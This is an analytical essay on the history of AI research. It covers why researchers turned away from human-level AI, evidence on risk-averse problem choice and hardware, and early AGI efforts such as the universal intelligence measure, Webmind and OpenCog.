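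A year before *Eye on the Prize*, AAAI made its own appeal to the same agency in a report edited by Grosz and Davis (1994), which shows how researchers had learned to answer the sponsors' question. The report opened with four families of "high-impact" systems: realistic simulations, specialists in finding information, project coaches, and teams of robots. It then described the research these systems would need, including learning and the coordination of perception, planning and action. Much of that research would also have helped someone trying to build a general machine. Anyone who judged the field by its promised applications would therefore have underestimated how much general work was going on. But a project that has to deliver a coach for project managers will probably drop any research the coach doesn't need.

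### The employment test

Nilsson returned to the subject in 2005 with *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!*, in an anniversary issue of AAAI's magazine. He argued that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay, and he based his employment test on this reasoning.

The test starts with a list of jobs. Nilsson took his list from America's Job Bank, which had more than 1,500, and printed a sample of 22, including receptionist, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper, geographer and marriage counsellor. Assessors judge what share of the jobs on the list can be done acceptably by machines, then repeat the exercise some years later.

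Suppose that in the first year machines can do the work of a proofreader and a financial examiner, but none of the other 20 jobs. The share is 2 out of 22, or 9%. Five years later they can also replace the receptionist, the paralegal, the computer programmer and the convention planner, which raises the share to 6 out of 22, or 27%. If the jobs they still can't do include those of the dishwasher, the roofer's helper and the housekeeper, the machines evidently lack hands or can't use them in untidy places.

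This meets one of Hayes and Ford's objections to the Turing test, that it gives no credit for partial success. In the same issue, Cohen (2005), in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, also judged tests by whether they help researchers make progress. Cohen found it paradoxical that people who say Turing's test sent AI down the wrong track often go on to demand an even harder one. Nilsson's test is certainly harder than Turing's. The Foresight Institute points out that the housekeeper's job alone includes the "Wozniak test", in which a robot has to make coffee in a randomly chosen home. Nilsson expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all those jobs, and his reply was, "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

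The test's assessors have to decide what counts as acceptable, and whether a job with fifty thousand workers should count for more than one with five hundred. A more serious problem is that the test measures automation rather than generality. If engineers wrote a separate program for each of the 1,500 jobs, the share would reach 100% even if none of the programs could learn a new job. The test still seems better than most alternatives, because people have a fairly clear idea of what it means to do a job badly. In *Steps Toward Super Intelligence II, Beyond the Turing Test*, Brooks later proposed two jobs as targets for research: caring for an elderly person at home and planning the logistics of a service.

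### Teaching one system many jobs

Nilsson proposed a general-purpose, "educable" system rather than 1,500 separate programs. It would start with a limited but extensive set of built-in abilities, including the ability to learn, and people would then teach it one job after another.

The idea went back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing suggested writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. In 1961 Minsky explained that the first problem has to be one the system can solve in a reasonable time with what it starts with, and each later problem has to be solvable by fairly simple combinations of the methods it has already learned. Otherwise the builders must either supply advanced abilities at the start or rely on something like the enormous trial and error of evolution. Nilsson thought that researchers had tried both alternatives and had got useful tools, but not human-level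 AI.

Some invented numbers show why the plan was attractive and why so few people paid for it. If a specialised program for one job takes 20 person-years to write, programs for all 1,500 jobs would take 30,000. If an educable system takes 5,000 person-years to build and one more to learn each job, it could do all 1,500 for 6,500 person-years, and it would take less work than specialised programs for anyone automating more than about 263 jobs. But a sponsor who wants to automate a single job would need 5,001 person-years for the educable system and only 20 for a specialised program.

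Almost every sponsor is in that position. A hospital wants a program for hospitals, and an army wants one for armies. They can all make sensible decisions, without being timid, and still leave the general system unbuilt, even if it would be the better investment for everyone together. This explanation assumes, however, that somebody knows the initial cost of the general system. In 2005 nobody could say whether an educable system would take 5,000 person-years or 500,000, or whether any amount of work with the methods of the time would have been enough.

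### The passage on respectability

Many readers know Nilsson's complaint from *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about the dangers of machines more intelligent than people. Bostrom quotes him as saying that concern for "respectability" has had a "stultifying effect" on some AI researchers. Nilsson hears them say that people used to criticise AI for its flossiness but it has now made solid progress, so "let us not risk losing our respectability." He says this conservatism has led to more work on weak AI and less on strong AI, in his sense of the terms rather than Searle's.

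The passage comes from Nilsson's history of the field, *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, whose web version is dated 13 September 2009. That is fourteen years after *Eye on the Prize* and five years before the 2014 book that made the passage well known. By then some companies were openly trying to build general AI, so a reader who took the passage to describe the field at that time would have been misled.

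Nilsson is a good witness to what his colleagues told him, but he wrote only of "some" researchers and gave neither names nor numbers. He was also quick to infer from what they said why they worked as they did. A researcher who has no idea how to build a general machine may well prefer to talk about protecting the field's reputation, because that sounds better than admitting ignorance.

Elsewhere in the book he gives a different explanation. He says that researchers turned to more modest and achievable goals during the "AI winter", when funding and confidence fell after the expert-systems boom of the 1980s. Companies and government agencies wanted better databases, networks and word processors, and AI researchers began to be satisfied with adding "bits of intelligence here and there". In this account, the field's caution came at least as much from what customers wanted as from researchers'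 timidity. When the computer scientist David Gelernter wrote that AI was "lost in the woods", Nilsson disagreed and recommended pursuing many different approaches.

### Minsky, McCarthy and Winston

Bostrom adds that Minsky, McCarthy and Patrick Winston, also founders of the field, shared Nilsson's view. All three were unhappy that the field had turned away from human-level intelligence, but they disagreed about what had gone wrong.

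Minsky was the harshest critic. In May 2003 Wired News reported a speech at Boston University in which he said that "AI has been brain-dead since the 1970s". He complained that the builders of expert systems had to start again with each new kind of problem, because their programs did not accumulate common sense. He said no computer could look around a room and describe what was in it. He also attacked a fad for "stupid little robots", saying that graduate students were wasting years soldering and repairing them instead of making them smarter. Douglas Lenat, with his Cyc project, was the only researcher he praised for taking on common sense as a whole.

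Feigenbaum told a story that supports Minsky's view of robots. According to Kuipers and colleagues, a large Japanese company asked him in 1993 to evaluate a humanoid that its laboratory had spent years developing. It could walk without falling and climb a flight of stairs, but it did no problem solving and had no goals. It had plenty of room inside for a computer, and Feigenbaum thought the project simply lacked people trained in AI.

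Minsky's praise for Cyc was less well judged. Lenat first thought Cyc would need a couple of million general facts and rules. By 2009 it had more than five million, and he had raised his estimate to 200 million. Nilsson, who wished the project well, reports that it still failed at reasoning problems people find easy, and that its huge knowledge base made some of its reasoning impractically slow. The project had spent decades doing what Minsky asked for, largely regardless of fashion, but computers still had no common sense.

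In *From Here to Human-Level AI*, first presented in 1996, McCarthy argued that slow progress and the demand to exploit AI's existing discoveries had led many people to mistakenly redefine AI. Some of the new definitions ruled out human-level AI because they left to people parts of the job that a human-level program would have to do itself. In his terms, researchers had settled for a "bounded informatic situation", in which someone has fixed in advance which facts matter, instead of the common-sense situation, in which the relevant facts are not fixed in advance.

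One of McCarthy's favourite puzzles shows the difference. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Once a programmer has reduced the puzzle to the numbers of people on each side, a computer can solve it almost instantly. But a person who hears the story may ask whether there is a bridge upstream, or whether the boat leaks. Someone had to decide that bridges and leaks were irrelevant before the program could start, and McCarthy wanted machines that could make that decision. GPS had also relied on people to make such decisions, so the weakness predated the retreat he was complaining about.

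Winston, who directed MIT's AI laboratory for 25 years, blamed the way researchers had organised themselves. At an MIT anniversary panel in 2011, he mentioned the fall in funding after the Cold War and the early attempts to commercialise AI, but he blamed "mechanistic balkanization" most. Researchers had split into groups by technique, such as neural networks or genetic algorithms, with separate conferences for each. People at a conference about one technique tend to choose problems that it can handle, and nobody works on the fundamental ones.

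The founders also disagreed about which direction bolder research should take. American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence* recalls an early quarrel between the "neats", who relied on deductive logic, and the "scruffies", who preferred analogy, metaphor and reasoning from examples. McCarthy was a neat and Minsky a scruffy. In a set of slides, McCarthy described logic as the most awkward approach "except for all the others that have been tried". He conceded that a system based on learning or evolution might reach human-level performance without anyone understanding how.

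### Replies to the founders

Brooks, who by then ran the MIT laboratory that Minsky had helped to found, told Wired News that Minsky's remark about robots might have been directed at him. He replied that robotics was driving some of the advances in computer vision and other kinds of machine intelligence. His own laboratory was building Cog, a humanoid robot meant to learn by interacting with people, so at least some of the work on robots was aimed at general intelligence.

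Brooks also described fairly precisely what was missing, in a list that Nilsson quotes of abilities for researchers to work towards: the object recognition of a two-year-old, the language of a four-year-old, the manual dexterity of a six-year-old and the social understanding of an eight-year-old. Each is narrow enough for a research group to work on, yet a machine with all of them would be well on the way to general intelligence. Nilsson thought working towards them might be a necessary step. The two men seem to have disagreed less about the goal than about whether existing work was leading there.

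Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, called Minsky's comments surprising and disappointing. He said that researchers had made tremendous progress in learning, vision, robotics and reasoning. Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, then president of AAAI, pointed to systems that found subtle patterns in huge amounts of data. He saw the question as which research strategy would lead from there to an integrated, autonomous agent. On this view, narrow work was real progress on a problem that nobody yet knew how to solve as a whole.

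*AI growing up*, an article from the previous decade, had made a similar case more cheerfully. It likens AI's position to that of aviation at the time of the first flight. Before then, nobody could get off the ground, so there was no reasonable way to compare designs. Once simple machines flew, people could experiment on them, and progress came quickly. According to the article, AI had just reached the same point, because researchers could finally build simple systems that worked. This is a good reason to build simple systems first, but it leaves open whether a given system is a step toward general intelligence or only works well at its own task.

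The facts favored Russell and Mitchell over Minsky. The techniques in Nilsson's 2008 lecture include reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, and backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks. Researchers developed much of this after the 1970s, so "brain-dead" was a poor description of the period. Both techniques later became central to general-purpose models. Minsky was right that no program had common sense in 2003, and none of the progress his critics cited showed how to provide it.

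### Caution and other explanations

By the 2000s the two sides largely agreed that most AI research had moved away from human-level intelligence, but they disagreed about why. Nilsson, Minsky and McCarthy complained about the change, while people who had changed direction acknowledged it without embarrassment.

Winograd had made one of the boldest attempts himself, with his program that talked about blocks, but he soon gave up that line of research to study how people and computers interact. In a 2004 e-mail that Nilsson prints, he wrote of "fundamental gulfs" between programs like his and whatever goes on in human brains. He thought that the relevant science might take decades or more, and that in the meantime AI had taken on "much more doable goals". Difficulty explains his decision better than worry about respectability does, because the program he left behind was one of the most admired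 in the field.

Nilsson gave another reason for the turn away from human-level AI in *Routes to the Summit*, a short talk abstract written about fifty years after the Dartmouth meeting. He compared human-level AI to an unclimbed mountain. When the going got hard, some climbers gave up on the summit and said it was nobler to use their equipment to help people along the way. The rest went back and improved their ropes and tools, which proved so useful that even more climbers left, for "green valleys" of problems in biology, business and defence. Fear isn't needed to explain why a statistician who can help find the gene behind a disease would prefer that to another attempt on the summit, which Nilsson thought might take fifty more years or longer to reach.

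The way researchers measured progress may have mattered too. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) uses interviews and computational analysis to trace how AI's idea of scientific progress changed from the 1980s. Until then, researchers and their patrons had treated AI as a basic science, in which specialists explored freely and judged one another's work. After that approach lost its funding, the American government pushed the field towards benchmarks, which are shared sets of test examples scored for accuracy. A group that raises the score on recognising handwritten digits from 97% to 98% has a result that nobody can dispute, whereas a year's work on a computer individual may produce only a machine that seems to behave a little more sensibly than before, and people may disagree about whether it does. Under this system, even an ambitious researcher would choose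 to work on the digits.

These explanations are compatible with some caution, and they probably reinforced one another. Attempts at a hard problem fail in public, researchers lose money and reputation, and they become careful. But the founders' testimony isn't enough to separate fear from the other causes. Each founder also preferred an approach that the field had neglected, which is a common reason for thinking that a field has become too cautious.

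Their own careers count against the strongest form of the complaint. Minsky and McCarthy had tenure, fame and excellent students, and nobody could have forced them to work on narrow applications such as airline reservations. They pursued common sense and human-level intelligence for decades, and by 2009 neither had a system that came close. Feigenbaum did more than anyone to promote expert systems, which are specialised programs, but he had not given up on the larger goal. In 2003 he was still calling the pursuit of machine intelligence the "manifest destiny" of computer science.

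## Evidence on whether researchers avoid risky problems

Studies of how scientists choose problems are a better test of Nilsson's complaint than the founders' recollections. Even if researchers did not fear ridicule, ordinary career incentives could lead them to neglect general intelligence when the field would gain from more attempts at it.

Suppose a narrow project succeeds 80% of the time and is worth 1 to the field, while a general project succeeds only 2% of the time but is worth 100. On average, the field gets 0.8 from the narrow project and 2.0 from the general one, so it is better off if people try the general one. But a researcher's expected benefit is different, because nobody can receive 100 units of credit. After a professorship, a major prize and a well-funded laboratory, further success adds little to a career, and other people get credit for building on the result. If the most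 credit a researcher can receive is 10, the narrow project is still worth 0.8 to them, but the general one is worth only 0.2.

The maximum credit would have to rise to 40 before the author found the two projects equally attractive. Persistence doesn't help much either, since someone who tries ten general projects over a career still has about an 82% chance of never succeeding.

The example depends heavily on the assumed 2% chance of success, which nobody in 1990 could have distinguished from a 0.2% chance. If the true chance is below 0.8%, the narrow project is better for the field too, and researchers are right to choose it.

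### Old and new links in chemistry

The largest study of such choices is about biomedical chemistry. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2013; published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2015) analysed about 6.5 million abstracts from an American index of medical papers. It treated each chemical as a point in a network and linked two chemicals when the same paper involved both. A later paper could repeat an old link, make a new link between known chemicals, or introduce a chemical not yet in the network. For example, one 2007 paper made a new link by showing that a small protein fragment protects nerve cells against a particular poison.

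Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8% of the links between chemicals in papers repeated old ones, 12.4% were new links between known chemicals, and 1.8% involved a new chemical. These shares hardly changed, although the number of untried links grew from 22 times the number of known ones to 188 times. UChicago Medicine's *Scientific research is conservative but could be accelerated, analysis finds* (2015) concludes from these shares that scientists were six times more likely to do "repeat" research. This overstates the finding, because the ratio counts links rather than studies. A paper that involves ten chemicals contributes 45 links, and many of them may be incidental. Most of the untried links were also probably not worth trying.

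The citation figures are more informative. In the three years after publication, papers with only old links received 8.38 citations on average, papers with a new link 11.00, and papers with a new chemical 12.90. A scientist who wants as many citations as possible should try a new chemical only if the project is at least 65% as likely to succeed as a safe one. Foster and colleagues think the real figure is lower. They could not check, because failed projects don't produce papers, but their guess is plausible. If it is right, chemists face much the same problem as the author in the example, because other scientists reward risky work, but not enough to make up for the failures.

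Some scientists take risks anyway. Foster and colleagues found that the winners of 137 prizes had introduced new chemicals and new links more often than typical scientists. They suggest that scientists take such risks because they hope for this kind of recognition. However, a study of winners leaves out people who took the same risks and won nothing, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether the winners were more far-sighted or "simply luckier".

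Inside Science quotes a researcher who thought that synthesis and step-by-step progress may sometimes matter more than disruptive innovation. The National Institutes of Health, the American government's main funder of medical research, asks reviewers to score proposals for innovation. He still called this "almost a joke" because, he said, very little innovative work survives a panel of 30 well-established scientists.

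### Funding that tolerates failure

Evans suggested funding scientists rather than projects, so that they could spread risk across their own work. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, had already studied a funder that does this, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI). HHMI gives its investigators great freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. NIH grants, by contrast, have short review cycles and deliverables set in advance, and are unlikely to be renewed if the project fails.

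HHMI chooses scientists who are already doing well, so simply comparing them with other scientists would overstate its effect. Azoulay and colleagues compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, giving most weight to those who most closely resembled the HHMI group. They also compared changes in output rather than levels. For example, if an HHMI investigator went from two highly cited papers to five after the appointment, while a similar NIH grantee went from two to three, they would attribute two of the investigator's three additional papers to HHMI.

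The study found that HHMI investigators produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and moved into new lines of inquiry. This is better evidence about causes than the chemistry network, because it follows people whose incentives changed. It still isn't conclusive, because weighting can only correct for differences that researchers can measure, and a selection committee good at picking scientists on the verge of a discovery would produce a similar result.

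Together, the two studies make it likely that ordinary grants and careers discourage risky research, and there is no obvious reason AI would be an exception. But they can't show that these pressures kept AI researchers away from general intelligence. A chemist who picks an untried pair of chemicals usually knows how to run the experiment and is unsure only of the result, whereas someone who wanted to build a general intelligence in 1990 didn't know which experiment to run. The careers of Minsky and McCarthy suggest that freedom to fail helps most when researchers have promising things to try.

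### The range of topics in AI

For *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) downloaded 1.84 million preprints, which are papers that researchers post online without waiting for a journal. They picked out the ones about AI and used software to sort them into more than 500 topics by which words tended to appear together.

One of their measures of diversity is equivalent to the chance that two papers drawn at random are on the same topic. If a field has ten topics of equal size, the chance is 10%. If one topic takes up 91% of the papers and the other nine take up 1% each, the chance is about 83%. The second field has as many topics but is much less diverse. Other measures also accounted for how different the topics were from one another.

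On most of these measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) spread to new uses, and then stagnated from 2017. "Narrowing" therefore slightly overstates the main result, although diversity fell in some versions of the analysis. The field was also growing so fast that 60% of the AI papers were published after 2018, so the number of people working on unusual ideas may well have grown even if their share did not.

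Papers with at least one author from a company covered a narrower range than the rest. They concentrated on deep learning and its commercial uses, such as advertising and recommendations, and paid less attention to health and ethics. They were also more influential, averaging 26 citations against 14 for other papers, and most of this advantage remained after Klinger and colleagues controlled for topic and year. The companies' main academic partners, such as Stanford and MIT, had fairly narrow profiles too. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed more than 4,000 researchers in 2024, describes AI research at the time as "becoming rapidly privatised". The survey did not measure this, but the description suggests that the influence of companies has grown since 2020.

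Researchers who depend on public money follow their funders as well. Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 25 AI specialists in Britain, some of whom tailored their proposals to government funding priorities. Many also admitted they often had to exaggerate slightly to get money. This fits the view that sponsors shape research but doesn't fit well with the idea that researchers are desperate to stay respectable, since people afraid of looking foolish would presumably promise less.

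### The hardware lottery

Computers also influence which ideas researchers pursue. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is named for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Neural networks are the main example. Training one mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. A computer can do many of these multiplications at once, but the standard processors of the 1980s and 1990s worked through instructions one by one and lost time moving numbers to and from memory. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the necessary algorithms, including backpropagation, but could not train networks with many layers. In the 2000s they found that graphics processors (GPUs), developed for video games, were much better at this arithmetic. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 ordinary processor cores to train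 a network to recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two ordinary cores and four GPUs.

For much of the same period, students of AI learned LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules like MYCIN's but were awkward for neural networks. Expert systems may therefore have been popular partly because they were easy to program.

Hooker argues that the hardware lottery continues because manufacturers now design chips for today's neural networks. A new generation of chips typically costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so few companies will build one for an unproven idea. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on specialised ones. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says the same could happen to alternatives to the transformer,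 the network design behind most language models, but also that concentrating on what existing chips do well speeds up progress.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) reasonably replies that researchers can influence hardware too, by writing algorithms for uncommon chips and so helping to create a market for them. But creating that market is hard. Thinking Machines built the Connection Machine, a computer with an unusual parallel design, in the 1980s and went bankrupt after its DARPA funding ran out. GPUs, by contrast, survived because millions of people wanted to play video games.

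### Herding and aversion

In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2025) studied how researchers responded once deep learning worked. They identified 5,359 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at those conferences until 2022. For each year, they scored how closely a person's new papers resembled that person's earlier ones, from 0 to 100.

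Bao and colleagues found no clear citation penalty for sticking to familiar work before 2012. After that, an extra ten points of similarity to researchers' earlier work went with about 0.3 more papers a year, but the papers ranked about two percentile points lower for citations. Researchers who had already been successful were slower to change. The penalty is small, and some of it may not come from persistence, because a person who has a very good new idea will probably both change topic and get more citations. But the conferences' topics also changed, becoming more and more like those of a newer conference that the pioneers of deep learning had founded.

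This is herding, in which researchers move towards the topics and methods that their colleagues and employers favour and their tools suit. It can look like an aversion to general intelligence because the favoured topics were specialised for decades. Conformity may well have kept researchers away from general AI when Nilsson first complained, but after about 2020 it drew large numbers of them towards general-purpose models, which are single trained models that people use for many unrelated tasks. A cautious doctoral student might have worked on recognising handwritten digits in 1995, but would probably have worked on language models in 2023.

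Researchers' work on general-purpose models suggests that most were not averse to general AI itself, since many of those who were would have stayed away despite the money and prestige. But working on these models doesn't necessarily mean sharing the aim of building general intelligence. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a 2025 AAAI survey in which only 23% of respondents put the direct pursuit of AGI ahead of designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit. Much of the work on general-purpose models may therefore come from people who would not have chosen general intelligence as a goal.

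The incentive problem also remains. A small improvement to a language model is now the sort of project that succeeds 80% of the time, while a completely different approach to general intelligence is unlikely to succeed.

### Whether anyone had a workable plan

The history of neural networks supports the rival explanation, that researchers did not pursue general intelligence because nobody knew how to build it. According to Bao and colleagues, most machine-learning researchers had thought deep networks required too much computation to be practical, and they were largely right until GPUs became available. Someone who chose a smaller problem in 1990 was not necessarily avoiding risk, since even researchers who believed in deep networks could not have trained large ones.

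But whether a plan is workable depends partly on how many people work on it. In the 1980s some researchers were already arguing that neural networks needed computers that could do many calculations at once. If more money had gone into such computers and their software, deep learning might have arrived earlier, though Hooker admits that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware. Some of the opposition was also a matter of taste rather than feasibility, since many researchers thought deep networks lacked theoretical elegance.

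The large shift to deep learning came after a neural network did far better than expected on a standard image-recognition test in 2012. This timing somewhat favours the simpler explanation, that researchers were waiting for a method that worked, over fear of ridicule. If fear had been the main obstacle, they should have moved when the subject became respectable, whether or not they had a method. The timing can't rule out fear, because the same success also made neural networks respectable.

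Before 2012, researchers may have been right to put a general project's chance of success well below 0.8%, the threshold at which it becomes worthwhile for the field. If so, their caution did the field little harm in the short run. But the odds were unlikely to improve unless somebody made early attempts that would probably fail.

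## 1997–2014: a small community tries to build AGI, and meets the first safety objections

From the late 1990s, a small group of researchers tried to build human-level AI, usually with little money. They renamed it artificial general intelligence and organised their own conferences. Some people in the same circle came to believe that building it would be more dangerous than failing to.

### A new name for an old aim

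Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), the earliest paper known to use the term AGI, warned about war. It argued that people limit how fast a country can arm itself, because they get tired, make mistakes and resist senseless wars. Machines that could replace them everywhere, from the mine to the command post, would remove that limit. Gubrud worried even more about nanotechnology, by which he meant molecular machines that might copy themselves in as little as fifteen minutes. At that rate, a country that started an hour after its rival would be four doublings behind and face sixteen times as many weapons as it had. He thought the worst case might be for both technologies to arrive together, and he wanted arms control in place before either did.

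The people who made the term popular had not heard of Gubrud. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title was too controversial, presumably because it implied that most AI researchers were working on something else, so he e-mailed friends for suggestions. He chose "artificial general intelligence", which came from Legg, who had once worked for him. They avoided "strong AI" because it made Deep Blue sound weak and because Searle had already given it another meaning. Goertzel did not love the new term either, and conceded that no real system will ever be totally general.

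The book came out in 2007, a year after Goertzel and others held a workshop in Maryland. An annual AGI conference began in 2008 at the University of Memphis, and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published its first volume in 2009. Someone with a design for a whole mind could now submit it to reviewers who thought the aim was legitimate. But these venues also separated AGI researchers further from everyone else, much like the balkanization Winston complained about.

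The aim did get some attention from the mainstream. In the mid-2000s Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher at Stanford, helped organise a workshop on human-level AI at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. In his letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, written nearly seventeen years later, Ng said that the topic had been controversial then and still was. He blamed a later wave of hype, some of it from entrepreneurs promoting their companies, for making many respectable scientists avoid the subject. He compared this with cold fusion, which for a time responsible scientists could not discuss without risking their reputations. His account supports Nilsson's complaint about respectability, but it suggests that researchers were reacting to exaggerated promises as well as to the aim itself.

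Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, reports a rough guess by Voss, who had written the early plan for a direct path to AGI, at why so few people were pursuing it. Voss thought that 80% of AI researchers did not want to work on general intelligence, that journals and funders pushed away 80% of those who did, and that 80% of the remainder started from the wrong ideas. Out of 1,000 researchers, that leaves 40 working on general intelligence and 8 on the right track, nearly all of them short of resources. By these figures, which are one enthusiast's impression, 800 of the 1,000 stayed away because they preferred other problems, and only 160 because of outside pressure.

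### Universal intelligence

Legg and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter tried to define exactly what a general intelligence would be good at. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In this framework, an agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to each action with an observation and a reward, a number showing how well the agent is doing. Chess fits the framework if the environment rewards winning. So does guessing the number of heads in two coin tosses.

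Their formula gives each agent a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments in E, each weighted by 2^(−K(μ)).

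The environments need weights because E contains infinitely many of them, and they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter halve an environment's weight for every additional bit in its description, so simple environments count most. They justify this with Occam's razor, the principle that people should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. On an intelligence test, for example, the accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

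Suppose there were only two environments. In the first, the agent has two buttons and earns a reward whenever it presses a different one from last time. The shortest program for this game is 5 bits long, so its weight is 1/32. The second is chess, with a 15-bit program and a weight of 1/32,768. (The lengths are invented, and a real description of chess would be much longer.) A chess program that always presses the same button earns 0 in the first game and 1 in the second, so it scores about 0.00003. A simple learner that soon learns to alternate buttons but is very bad at chess might earn 0.6 in the first game and 0 in the second, so it scores about 0.019, roughly 600 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program.

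The measure also gives higher scores to agents that plan ahead. In another of their examples, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then collect a larger one on the way down. Over two turns, climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as resting. An agent that looks only one turn ahead never chooses to climb, so it scores lower in this environment and in every other one where getting a larger reward requires giving up a smaller one first.

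Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because nobody can compute K for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all the shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. A researcher who finds a 200-bit description therefore knows that K is at most 200, but may never know whether it is 150. The agent with the highest possible score, which Hutter had earlier defined and named AIXI, is uncomputable for the same reason.

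Other objections concern what the formula measures. Legg and Hutter point out that changing the programming language used to measure K adds at most a fixed number of bits, which they expect to be small. But even 20 additional bits would cut an environment's weight by a factor of about a million, so the choice of language could change the ranking of two agents. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects the appeal to Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Pei Wang, another AGI researcher, defined intelligence roughly as adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources. By that standard, the formula leaves out the main difficulty because it doesn't account for how much computing an agent needs. The formula makes the difference between narrow and general skill precise, but researchers couldn't use it to tell whether the past year's work had brought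 a machine closer to general intelligence.

### Webmind

Years before this definition appeared, in August 1997, Goertzel and several friends incorporated a company in New York, later called Webmind, to create and sell the first truly intelligent computer program. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, Goertzel (2001) recalls that the first investment was enough for only a few months, so the company planned to pay its way by using parts of the unfinished program to predict financial markets.

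The design followed Goertzel's theory that a mind is a large population of small agents that recognise patterns, act on one another and create new agents. In the software, a node could represent a text, a concept or a series of share prices, and a link represented a relation between nodes, such as similarity. The system had about a hundred types of node and a dozen types of link. Activity spread along the links and helped determine which nodes got processor time. Other processes combined nodes, set goals and drew conclusions. For example, given that birds fly and that flying objects can fall, the system could conclude that birds can fall, even if it had no record of a bird falling.

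Much of this was harder than Goertzel had expected. The team hoped the program would learn language by finding patterns in texts, but this worked poorly, so they added grammatical rules written by linguists. They then decided the program should learn from experience, as a child does. For example, it might understand moving house by analogy with moving a file from one directory to another. The money ran out before they got this part working.

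Webmind grew to 130 employees, 60 of them in Brazil, where programmers rebuilt the core of the system from scratch. At the start of 2001 the system finally ran with all its modules together, on many machines, with millions of nodes and billions of links. But it was hundreds of times too slow for anyone to teach it seriously. It also had hundreds of interacting settings. Even a hundred settings with two possible values each would allow about 10^30 combinations, and the system ran too slowly for anyone to test enough of them to find good ones.

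The company closed that spring. An overseas investor had withdrawn after eight months of negotiation, another round of funding had fallen through, and the collapse of internet shares had driven away customers. Goertzel also blamed poor marketing and the lack of an attractive product. He considered the program three-quarters finished, and wrote that with new funding a first version could hold intelligent conversations within 18 to 24 months. He expected that a couple of years after that, it would be rewriting its own code to become more intelligent.

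TechTalks' *All roads lead to AGI, or do they?* (2022) argues that Webmind failed because it tried to solve intelligence in general and assumed that profits would follow. This is partly fair, but the company also had narrower products, including a document-sorting program that Goertzel says was far more accurate than its competitors. These products used only parts of the main program, or rules it had produced, because the main program was too slow for most commercial uses. The company closed for lack of money, but the program had not worked even while it was funded. By June 2001 Goertzel was looking for investors in a new firm that would apply the technology to gene and protein data, the kind of specialised work he had hoped to get beyond.

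### OpenCog

Goertzel's next major project was OpenCog, an open-source framework that he launched in 2008 so that other people could contribute. It is built around a shared memory called the Atomspace. *What Kind of Programming Language Best Suits Integrative AGI?* (2020) describes this as a large network whose nodes and links carry weights, and which several AI methods work on at once. One method, Probabilistic Logic Networks, draws uncertain conclusions from stored facts. Another, MOSES, searches for useful procedures by generating many small programs, testing them, and varying the ones that do best.

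Goertzel's main idea, which he called cognitive synergy, was that each method should help the others when they get stuck. Suppose a virtual dog has to fetch a ball from behind a wall. MOSES tries thousands of short programs, and none of them gets the dog any closer. The logic component finds a stored fact about a gate in the wall and infers that the dog should go there first. MOSES can then restrict its search to programs that send the dog to the gate first. This kind of help is a sensible response to the combinatorial explosion. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) gives much the same explanation, that a stuck process may never reach a confident answer without help from the others.

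The working software was more modest. Around 2008 Goertzel and colleagues used a forerunner of OpenCog to control virtual dogs that learned simple tricks from imitation and reward. The components worked separately, and researchers could use them for other purposes, but getting them to work together took much longer. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (2017) presents a common scheme for controlling the different processes, but says OpenCog did not yet follow it systematically. By 2023 the project was rebuilding the framework under the name Hyperon. *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) says the overall design from 2012 still applied. This could mean the design was sound, or that no result had been clear enough to show what was wrong with it.

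### Progress without a yardstick

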